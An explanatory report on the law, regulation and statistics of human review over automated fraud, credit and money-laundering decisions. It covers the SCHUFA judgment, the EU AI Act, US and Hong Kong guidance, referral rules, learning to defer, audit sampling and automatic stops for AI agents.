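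SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit-rating company, calculates how likely people are to repay loans and sells the scores to banks. After a bank received a woman's score and refused her a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave her only general information and argued that it had made no decision about her, because the bank was free to lend her the money.

The Court of Justice rejected that argument in December 2023. It reasoned that the word "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a score, and that SCHUFA's calculation was fully automated. The referring German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. The score therefore affected the applicant significantly, even though a bank sent the refusal. The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when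 entering, carrying out or ending a contract.

The Court was worried about a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. The applicant then couldn't get an explanation of the score from SCHUFA, and the bank usually wouldn't know enough about the calculation to give one. The judgment doesn't make every credit score unlawful, because an exception may apply. It also doesn't set a percentage above which a bank relies too strongly on a score.

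### A bank account frozen on a fraud score

The same reasoning could apply to fraud screening. Suppose a supplier's scoring model rates bank customers from 0 to 100 for signs that they are moving stolen money. Each week, 50 customers of one bank score above 90. An employee looks at each case and freezes 49 of the accounts. One of the frozen accounts belongs to a nurse who can't pay her rent while the bank investigates.

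Losing access to her money probably affects the nurse as seriously as being refused a loan. The freeze also concerns how the bank carries out its contract with her. The employee followed the score in almost all cases, so a court could find that the supplier had already made the decision when it calculated the score. If the bank built the model itself and froze accounts automatically, its own decision would be fully automated, so nobody would need to rely on the SCHUFA judgment.

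However, a 98% agreement rate doesn't prove that the employee deferred to the score. If 49 of the 50 customers were moving stolen money, a careful investigator would freeze the same 49 accounts. The bank could defend itself better by showing that the employee examined transactions and contacted customers before deciding, and that she could leave an account open without her manager's permission.

Even if the freeze counts as an automated decision, it may be lawful. The GDPR's preamble lists fraud monitoring among the purposes for which a law may authorise such decisions, or the bank might argue that quick freezes are necessary for its contract with the nurse. If the bank relies on the contract, she can demand that a person reconsider the freeze, but the bank doesn't need to involve one before freezing the account. The review can lift the freeze, but too late for any rent she has already missed.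 If the account belonged to a company, Article 22 wouldn't apply, because it covers only people.

EU banks will face a more direct requirement from 10 July 2027, when a new anti-money-laundering regulation starts to apply. Banks may use AI for decisions under the regulation, but they will need meaningful human intervention in any decision to refuse, begin or continue a customer relationship. Customers will be able to ask for an explanation and challenge the decision, except where it concerns a suspicious activity report. The bank therefore couldn't close the nurse's account over money laundering without meaningful human intervention. The regulation doesn't clearly extend this requirement to temporary freezes, so the bank might still be able to automate those.

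### Why emergency triage is high-risk and fraud detection isn't

The EU's AI Act places extra requirements on "high-risk" systems. These include AI that assesses a person's creditworthiness, except when it is used to detect financial fraud, and AI that triages emergency patients. As a result, software that only suggests which emergency patient a doctor should see first is subject to stricter requirements than software that freezes someone's savings over suspected fraud. The fraud exception doesn't remove the GDPR's protections, so a person whose savings are frozen can still rely on Article 22 of the GDPR.

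Under the EU AI Act, a hospital that uses high-risk triage software must assign trained and competent people to oversee it and give them the authority and support they need. The supplier must design the software so that these people can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it. The Act doesn't require a nurse to confirm every urgency level the software assigns, although it generally requires two qualified people to confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, before anyone acts on it.

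The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to delay them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as emergency triage, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which include many medical devices. The agreement was provisional and needed formal adoption, so a hospital should check the published law before planning around these dates.

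### The US guidance that leaves agents out

US bank regulators have chosen to say very little about individual decisions. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced their 2011 guidance on models and withdrew a 2021 statement on applying it to systems that detect money laundering. The replacement, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), does not cover generative or agentic AI, or simple rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it.

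The result is odd when a bank uses all three kinds of software on one alert. The guidance probably does not cover a rule that adds up a nail salon's cash deposits and compares the total with $30,000. It covers a scoring model that ranks the resulting alert, but not an agent that then investigates the salon and recommends closing the alert, although the agent may have the most influence on the outcome.

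For models that it does cover, the guidance describes good practice. Banks generally validate a model before using it, compare its output with what later happened, and keep monitoring it as customers and markets change. They should give more attention to models that influence large parts of the business or help the bank meet legal requirements. The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", which means critical examination of a model by experts with enough independence and standing to get it changed. These experts test the model as a whole, and the guidance does not require a person to confirm the score a model gives a particular customer.

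The guidance excludes agents, but the agencies say in a footnote that a bank's risk management and governance should determine the controls for tools outside the guidance. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reads this to mean that agents remain subject to the general expectations for any bank activity. Those expectations are broad, so two banks could reasonably adopt very different controls for the same agent.

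The guidance isn't enforceable. The agencies say they won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they may act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Smaller banks can buy the same agents but will usually have fewer specialists to test them.

### A promised consultation and a framework for examiners

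When the OCC announced the guidance in April, it said the agencies would "in the near future" ask for information about banks' use of AI, including agents. OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026), which run to 2 December, list no such request. The agencies could have published it elsewhere, but the OCC would probably have announced it in a bulletin, as it did the plan. Such a request would gather opinions and wouldn't impose new rules, according to The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*.

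*Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported in October that three top US regulators were questioning banks about advanced AI. According to its sources, the questions included whether banks could control increasingly autonomous systems. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and their umbrella group has published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

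The OCC then issued a framework for its examiners on 4 November, aimed mainly at the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance leaves out. It calls AI "Super Intelligence", the term the Trump administration now uses for all AI. OCC (2026) suggests that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow. For example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts. An examiner who followed this approach would worry more about an agent that closes alerts than about a more sophisticated one that summarises them.

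The OCC's framework distinguishes two forms of human control, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). A "human in the loop" reviews and approves an output before the bank uses it, while a "human on the loop" monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to step in. Banks may choose between them based on factors such as the consequences of an error, whether they can reverse it, and how many cases the system handles.

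High volume favours monitoring agents over approving each of their decisions. If an agent proposes to close 5,000 alerts a day and a person needs six minutes to approve each closure, the bank needs about 63 full-time reviewers. It therefore has a strong practical reason to put a few people on the loop to monitor the agent instead. They would have the "practical ability" to step in only if they could see a fault quickly, stop the agent and reopen the alerts.

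Morrison Foerster stresses that the framework creates no new requirements or expectations for banks. The framework mostly describes what a bank "may" or "could" do. Banks can still learn from it what an examiner is likely to ask, and a bank that can't explain who could stop its agent would struggle to argue that it manages the risk well.

### Must a person close an alert or file a report?

US rules require a bank to file a suspicious activity report when it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect certain crimes, but they don't appear to require an employee to make that judgment in each case. The examiners' manual describes a final decision maker, and most banks have one, but the manual explains how examiners assess banks and isn't a regulation. National banks must promptly tell their directors about the reports they have filed, but this rule doesn't require directors to approve each report.

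The rules are even looser for alerts that a bank closes. FinCEN and the bank regulators said in October 2025 that banks don't have to document a decision not to file a report. A bank could therefore lawfully keep much less detailed records of the alerts its agent closes than of those it escalates, even though any crimes the agent missed would be among the closed alerts.

Some duties do fall on people. A bank must train its staff, arrange independent testing and name at least one individual to coordinate and monitor its daily compliance with the Bank Secrecy Act. Since 2021, the law has also required that the duty to maintain the compliance programme be "performed by" persons in the United States who are accessible to regulators. This seems more likely to stop a bank from moving responsibility for its programme abroad than to bar software from performing any of the duty. Software isn't a person,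 but the requirement concerns the programme as a whole, and "person" in US statutes normally includes companies.

In April, FinCEN (2026) proposed reforming these programmes to produce better results for banks and law enforcement. The proposal would count a bank's effective use of AI in its favour, but wouldn't require banks to use AI or excuse them from reporting suspicious activity. This could still change banks' incentives, since some hesitate to replace an inefficient system that their examiners have already accepted. Much would depend on how a bank proves that its AI is effective, because examiners who accepted faster reviews and fewer alerts as proof could reward a bank that misses more crime.

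Comments on FinCEN's proposed rule closed on 9 June. That day, the House Republicans French Hill and Warren Davidson urged FinCEN to let institutions use AI throughout their programmes, according to Ripon Advance's *Hill supports final FinCEN rule that advances AI* (2026). The rule was still not final on 10 September, when American Banker's *FinCEN's AML overhaul* (2026) advertised a seminar on preparing for it. The OCC proposed a matching rule for its own banks in April, and its list of bulletins shows no final version by 2 December. So FinCEN's rule is probably still a proposal too, and banks can't yet rely on it.

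No rule governs who closes alerts, so a bank can let an agent do it, but the bank remains liable if its monitoring programme fails. TD Bank paid about $3 billion over a programme that failed to monitor most of its transactions, and regulators didn't need to find an employee who had misjudged each one. A bank whose agent closes the wrong alerts is in a similar position.

### Hong Kong puts the board in charge

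Hong Kong's regulator, the HKMA, is clearer about who is responsible. In its June 2026 report on financial crime, it says that when AI influences risk assessments or decisions, responsibility remains "firmly with senior management and Boards". Banks must be able to explain how their models work, how they validate the results and how they manage bias, declining accuracy and over-reliance. Because over-reliance is included, directors also have to answer for how staff use the models. A bank that has tested its agent but not whether analysts catch the agent's mistakes would meet only part of this requirement.

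The HKMA is also pushing banks to use more AI. In 2024, it asked banks with significant operations in Hong Kong to study whether AI could improve their monitoring and to draw up plans for introducing it. It now tracks each bank's plan and expects directors and senior managers to show progress over 24 months. It wants evidence of improvements such as better detection, fewer unnecessary alerts and faster investigations.

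The two regulators differ over how much separate risk management AI needs. HKMA recommends that boards approve a statement of how much AI risk they will accept, and that banks test for possible failures every year. The OCC tells its examiners that banks don't need a separate risk appetite for AI and should manage its risks within the existing categories. HKMA's approach makes it harder for directors to say they didn't know what an agent was doing, while the OCC's avoids paperwork for a bank that uses AI only to summarise documents.

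Neither regulator requires an analyst to approve each closure. If an agent in Hong Kong wrongly closed an alert about a mule account, the bank's directors would be responsible even though no one at the bank had made the decision. They would have to explain why they had allowed the agent to close such alerts and how the bank had checked its work.

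## How can referral rules and audits make human review effective?

Human review works best when software refers the cases that a person is likely to decide better, and no more of them than the team can handle. The bank or hospital must also check some of the cases that the software didn't refer, or it can't know how many mistakes the software makes. Researchers have tested several referral rules, though mostly with simulated reviewers. The mathematics of audits is better established, and it shows that a thousand errors can remain undetected even when a sample of a few hundred cases contains none.

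### When is a case worth a person's time?

The classic referral rule dates from a 1970 paper by Chow. In its simplest form, every wrong decision carries a loss of 1 and every referral a loss of c. With two possible answers, such as fraudulent or honest, the system should refer a case when the probability of fraud lies between c and 1 − c, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains. If c is 0.2, meaning a referral is a fifth as bad as a mistake, the system decides alone when that probability is below 20% or above 80%. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives the general version, in which the system refers a case when the expected loss from deciding it automatically is at least the loss from referring it.

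That cost should include the reviewer's own mistakes. As before, p is the probability of fraud, L the loss from approving a fraud and C the cost of refusing an honest customer. R is the cost of the reviewer's time. The reviewer approves a share m of frauds and refuses a share w of honest customers. The system should refer a case when

min(p·L, (1 − p)·C) > R + p·m·L + (1 − p)·w·C.

The left side is the cost of the better automatic decision, and the right side is the cost of review. For the online shoe shop, L was $85 and C was $40. Suppose a review costs $4, and the reviewer approves 20% of frauds and refuses 5% of honest customers.

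| Probability of fraud | Best automatic decision | Its expected cost | Expected cost with review | Saving from review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Approve | $1.70 | $6.30 | −$4.60 |
| 10% | Approve | $8.50 | $7.50 | $1.00 |
| 32% | Either | $27.20 | $10.80 | $16.40 |
| 60% | Refuse | $16.00 | $15.00 | $1.00 |
| 90% | Refuse | $4.00 | $19.50 | −$15.50 |

The shop should refer orders with a probability of fraud between about 9% and 62%. Review helps most near 32%, the threshold at which approving and refusing cost the same. At 90%, review does harm because the reviewer would approve a fifth of the frauds that the software would have refused.

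### Should the riskiest cases come first?

Many review queues put the highest scores at the top, which would be a mistake for this shop. But if its software approved every order that nobody reviewed, each review would save 70p − 6 dollars, or $57 for an order with a 90% probability of fraud, so the riskiest orders should come first. The best way to sort a queue therefore depends on what happens to the cases nobody opens. Money-laundering alerts usually resemble orders that are approved unless someone reviews them, since the bank takes no action until an investigator finds something suspicious.

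*Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) derives a similar result for security alerts. More human review reduces false alarms, but it can also reduce detection if analysts miss some real attacks. The payment company in the first example flagged 900 frauds and 9,990 legitimate payments a day. If it blocked every flagged payment automatically, it would stop all 900 frauds. Analysts with the shoe shop reviewer's error rates would stop only 720 but would release about 9,490 legitimate payments.

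Chow's rule also needs accurate probabilities, and *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls exact knowledge of them impossible in practice. But the estimates only have to put each case on the correct side of a threshold. With a threshold of 80%, a case is handled the same way whether its true probability is 88% or 96%.

A rule that refers only doubtful cases misses confident mistakes, like those in the chatbot test on psychiatric emergencies. *Mapping the Landscape of Care Providers' Quality Assurance Approaches for AI* describes a partial remedy for medical images, in which software compares each new scan with the model's training data and refers unusual ones to people. If the model was trained on adults, a child's scan might then go to a person even if the model was confident about the diagnosis.

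A bank could give its agent similar rules that don't depend on confidence. For example, it could require the agent to refer an alert whenever the agent failed to retrieve a record, or when the only innocent explanation came from the customer. The second rule would send the nail salon's alert to an analyst, who could check whether the second shop exists.

### Choosing the right reviewer

Learning to defer, a branch of machine learning, extends Chow's rule by estimating how likely each reviewer is to be right about a particular case. The software decides the case itself if it is more likely to be right than any reviewer, and otherwise refers it to the reviewer most likely to be right. Some tests leave out reviewers' mistakes. *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* calculates its overall score assuming that experts correctly diagnose every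 patient referred to them, so the score would probably be lower with real doctors.

The best analyst can't take every case, so the system also has to account for how many cases each person can review. Suppose Ana and Ben each have time for one of two alerts. Ana has a 95% chance of getting the first right and a 90% chance with the second, while Ben's chances are 90% and 60%. If the system gives Ana the first alert because she is better at it than Ben, he gets the second and their average chance of being right is 77.5%, compared with 90% if they swap.

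Testing such methods requires many decisions by known reviewers, and banks rarely publish these. Alves, Sampaio and colleagues (2023), in *FiFAR*, therefore created 50 simulated analysts to review artificial bank-account applications from a public dataset of one million, modelled on real ones. For each simulated decision, they reversed the correct answer with a probability that depended on the application and, for many analysts, on a fraud model's score. Some analysts followed that score closely, some relied on only a few details, and some were especially likely to refuse older applicants.

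The researchers tested 300 scenarios with different workloads and numbers of absent analysts. In the basic method, the system refused the 5% of applications with the highest scores, assigned the next riskiest to analysts at random until they had no time left, and accepted the rest. In the planned method, it predicted each analyst's errors and looked for the best way to assign a whole batch. The researchers weighted one missed fraud as heavily as about 19 wrongly refused applicants. The fraud model alone had a weighted error of 918.

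| Team of analysts | Cost with random assignment | Cost with planned assignment |
|---|---|---|
| All types | 746–768 | 765–789 |
| Standard | 731–742 | 773–788 |
| Follow the model's score closely | 813–816 | 783–810 |
| Rely on few details | 752–766 | 737–755 |
| Unfair to older applicants | 712–736 | 682–714 |

Review reduced the cost in every row, but planned assignment did better than random assignment only for the three groups whose habits were easier to predict. Random assignment did better for the mixed team. Alves and colleagues suggest that the analysts' records contained too few frauds for the system to learn which analysts would miss them.

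The analysts who followed the model's score closely reduced the cost least under either method. All the groups were about equally accurate on average, so these analysts probably helped less because they repeated the model's mistakes. A bank can therefore get little benefit from accurate analysts if they defer to the model.

Review also didn't fix the model's bias against older applicants. On its own, the model wrongly refused older applicants about three times as often as younger ones. With the mixed team and random assignment, the ratio was slightly higher, at about 3.4.

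Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) got better results from planning in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, which used new teams of nine simulated analysts. Their method needs only one analyst's decision on each past case, which is what a bank normally has. It reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% and clearly beat an established method in five of six scenarios. In one scenario, the cost of errors was 3.40 per 100 alerts, compared with about 4.0 for random assignment and 4.58 for the software alone.

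Such a system may give the best analyst the hardest cases, which would make her record look worse than her colleagues'. Alves and colleagues suggest regularly giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases. A manager could then compare the analysts fairly, and the system could detect changes in their habits.

### When reviewers get tired or run out of time

An analyst may become less reliable as the day goes on. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) cite a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, when the usual number was about 50. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* describes their system, which counts how many cases a person has already handled. Their simulated reviewers improve as they warm up and then get worse, so the system may decide a hard case itself late in the day. It was more accurate than earlier methods, but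 the tests used image collections, not fraud cases.

Analysts of instant payments also face a deadline. In Brazil's Pix system, which handles about 5.9 billion transfers a month, a bank may hold a suspicious payment for up to 30 minutes by day and 60 at night. If no analyst decides in time, the payment goes through. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) simulates this system using public data from Brazil's central bank.

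Under one fixed referral rule, 52% of alerts expired before anyone resolved them. Scheduling the same total hours to match when alerts arrived reduced that to 2%. A bank with a similar backlog should check whether its shifts match the arrival of alerts before it buys a better model.

In the simulation, a fixed rule that automatically blocked some payments did better than one that took account of the queue when the review team was at full strength, but not with half the team. A bank that cuts its review staff should therefore retest its referral rule. The simulation can't predict losses at a real bank, partly because no public figures show how much fraud Brazilian banks already prevent by scoring payments.

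### Why reviewed cases give a false picture

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a system that must learn, while already in use, when to refer cases to a person. It receives feedback only on the cases it refers, and only after a person has reviewed them. A bank has the same difficulty measuring its agent's accuracy.

Suppose an agent closes 9,000 of 10,000 alerts and refers the other 1,000, and analysts find 400 of those suspicious. According to the bank's records, the agent referred every suspicious alert. But if 2% of the closed alerts were also suspicious, it missed 180 of 580, or 31%. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for judging a new system come from the decisions of the system it is meant to improve.

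When a company blocks a payment, it doesn't learn whether the payment was fraudulent, because a cardholder can't dispute a payment that never went through. Tax, de Vries and colleagues at the travel site Booking.com list this among the practical problems of fraud departments in *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021). If a company records every blocked payment as fraud, its wrongful refusals will count as successes. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) simulated a similar process and found that the false positive rate in the records differed from the real one.

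Insurers that investigate only the most suspicious claims train their models on unrepresentative data. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) recommends choosing claims partly at random, with more suspicious claims more likely to be chosen. An insurer that did this would find somewhat less fraud at first but could correct its model.

Hospitals that use AI only to order a reading list mostly avoid this problem, because radiologists can count the urgent scans that the software ranked low.

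### Checking alerts that the software closed

A bank can estimate its agent's missed cases by having investigators reopen a random sample of closed alerts. Suppose the agent closed 100,000 alerts and investigators check 300 without finding a mistake. If the true error rate is e, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − e)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper limit is the error rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

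1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.99%.

Up to about 1,000 alerts could still have been closed wrongly. To lower that limit to 0.1%, or 100 alerts, investigators would have to check 2,995 closed alerts without finding a mistake.

| Alerts checked | Mistakes found | 95% upper limit | Possible errors in 100,000 | Staff time at 30 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 0.99% | About 1,000 | 150 hours |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% | About 1,600 | 150 hours |
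| 2,995 | 0 | 0.1% | About 100 | About 1,500 hours |

Finding no errors in a sample of 300 closures is weak evidence that few closures were wrong. If 500 of the 100,000 closures were wrong, the investigators would still have a 22% chance of finding none of them.

The calculation also assumes that investigators recognise every mistake they see. If they catch only 60%, like the reviewer in an earlier example, the limit after 300 clean checks rises from 0.99% to about 1.7%. Investigators should therefore gather their own evidence instead of rereading the agent's report. The sample must also be random, because a manager who picks straightforward files will underestimate the error rate.

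### Letting some payments through

A payment company can find out how many honest customers it refuses by approving a small random share of the payments it would normally block. Stripe apparently does this to measure recall. In *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models*, a talk about Stripe's fraud models, Manapat points out that this also provides fairer training data, since the frauds in a new model's training data would otherwise be mainly those the old model missed.

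If a company would block 10,000 payments a day but approves a random 1% of them as a test, 100 go through. If 60 of those turn out to be fraudulent at a loss of $85 each, the test costs $5,100 a day, and the company learns that roughly 40% of the payments it blocks are legitimate. It can reduce the cost by approving fewer of the riskiest payments. An approved payment that had a 1 in 1,000 chance of approval then counts as 1,000 payments in the estimate, while one with a 1 in 20 chance counts as 20. This makes the estimate less precise, because a few heavily weighted payments can have a large effect on it.

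A bank can't use this experimental method on payments to people under sanctions, because the law requires it to block those payments. For refused medical treatments, an insurer can instead ask independent clinicians to review a random sample of the refusals.

### Planting known mistakes

Neither kind of sample shows whether analysts notice when the agent is wrong. A bank can measure this by adding cases to the queue whose correct answers are known and attaching a wrong recommendation to each. The mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues used this method in a laboratory.

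In a live queue, planted mistakes should be much rarer, because reviewers may become more alert when they see many. If 1% of cases are planted, an analyst who handles 80 a day will see about four a week. A team that catches 30 of 50 planted mistakes has an estimated catch rate of 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 46% to 74%. The test takes review time, and staff must remove the planted cases before anyone freezes a real account or files a report.

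### Evidence that goes out of date

An audit from March may not reflect fraud in June, because criminals change their methods. Deng (2026) proposes in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* that software should decide cases alone only while recent audits support it. The company first sets a limit, such as 2% fraud among automatically approved payments. It then uses random audits to calculate an upper bound on the error rate and adds an allowance for how much may have changed since. If the total exceeds 2%, people review the payments.

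In one example, the company had 6,643 audited payments that were 15 days old on average, and 85 of them were fraudulent. With no allowance for change, the upper limit on the fraud rate was 1.91%, so the software could approve low-scoring payments. It approved 2,777 of 3,267 payments and sent the other 490 to people, who also audited 308 of the approved ones. Of the approved payments, 41, or 1.5%, were fraudulent.

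Auditing too few cases can increase the work for human reviewers, as can auditing too many. On a dataset of online payments, people reviewed 27.0% of cases when the audit rate was 5%, 23.2% when it was 10%, and 37.6% when it was 30%. At the 5% rate, the software often lacked the evidence to decide alone, and at the 30% rate, audits took up much of the time the software saved. In the main tests on three datasets, people reviewed 24%, 46% and 43% of cases.

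Deng also proves that past audits can't guarantee today's error rate unless the company assumes a limit on how fast the error rate can change. Choosing that limit is difficult. At the highest limit tested, the software was no longer allowed to decide alone on any of the three datasets. But in a separate test on artificial account applications, it still decided 99% of cases, although the test plan required it to hand all of them to people. These audits were simulated on old data, and no bank has yet shown that the method works in daily use.

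### Trying a system before relying on it

In a silent trial, people still decide every case, without seeing the software's output. The Istanbul triage study worked this way, so the models' mistakes couldn't harm the children.

A silent trial is expensive because the organisation pays for both the software and a full team, and it can take months. If a bank reviews 2,000 alerts a month and 5% are suspicious, it gets only 100 suspicious alerts a month to test the agent on. If the agent finds 75 of those 100, its true recall could be anywhere from about 66% to 84%. The trial also can't show whether analysts will defer to the agent once they see its advice.

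Stricter tests before release also have a downside. *Selection-Aware Certification of Client-Constrained Fraud Rule Portfolios Under Synthetic Distribution Shift* (2026) found, using synthetic data, that when sets of fraud rules were certified, fewer of the released sets fell below the required standard, but the company could release fewer sets.

Next, the organisation can let the software decide a small share of real cases. If the payment company from the earlier example had tried its faulty update on 1% of payments, it would have blocked 60 honest customers in six hours instead of 6,000. The global bank in Hong Kong ran a pilot before it formally launched its monitoring system. Assigning cases at random makes the comparison fairer, as in the Swedish breast-screening trial.

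A staged release delays any benefit for customers outside the trial, and small faults can remain hidden. In a 1% trial, an update that wrongly blocks 0.1% of payments would affect only one customer every two hours, and staff could easily overlook the complaints.

### Limits, automatic stops and reversible actions

A limit on the number of actions can contain a fault that the trials missed. Suppose the payment company normally blocks 500 payments an hour, and the faulty update adds 1,000. A limit of 750 automatic blocks an hour would stop the blocking after 30 minutes, when the update had wrongly blocked about 500 customers. But a real attack with stolen cards would also trigger the limit, so once blocking stops, the company should switch to its previous model or ask customers for extra verification rather than approve every payment.

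Brazil uses a similar safeguard for customers' transfers. Zeimarani and colleagues describe a R$1,000 limit on Pix transfers from personal accounts between 8 p.m. and 6 a.m., which customers can raise. The limit restricts what a thief can take overnight, but it also inconveniences customers with urgent bills to pay.

A bank can use its audits to trigger an automatic stop. For example, it might check 300 alerts that the agent has closed each week and suspend automatic closure if three or more were closed wrongly. If the true error rate were 0.1%, this rule would stop the agent needlessly about once in five years. If the rate rose to 2%, the rule would have a 94% chance of stopping the agent in the first week, compared with only 58% at an error rate of 1%. The bank also needs enough staff to handle the alerts while the agent is off, or a backlog will build up.

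New software should start with actions that people can undo. A short hold on an instant transfer is easy to lift, but an approved transfer is hard to reverse. In 2025, Brazil's recovery procedure returned only 9% of the money in accepted fraud claims. The recipient's bank in Brazil may block a suspicious incoming payment for up to 72 hours. This gives people time to investigate, but an honest recipient may need the money that day. In healthcare, an insurer can reverse a refusal, but the patient may already have spent weeks in pain.

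### Appeals as a warning

Appeals are a poor measure of the overall error rate, but a sudden rise in successful ones can reveal a fault. In Michigan, the high rate of successful appeals should have been reason enough to suspend the automated system and check a random sample.

This works only if people can appeal easily. Since September 2026, Brazilian users whom a bank has marked as suspected fraudsters can contest the marking and must get a decision within seven days. In Medicare's WISeR trial, where patients can't formally appeal a refused request before treatment, CMS could track how often companies approve a resubmission with no new evidence. Someone has to investigate these cases, which takes staff away from the ordinary queue. Wrongly closed money-laundering alerts produce no appeals, so a bank has to rely on its random samples to find them.
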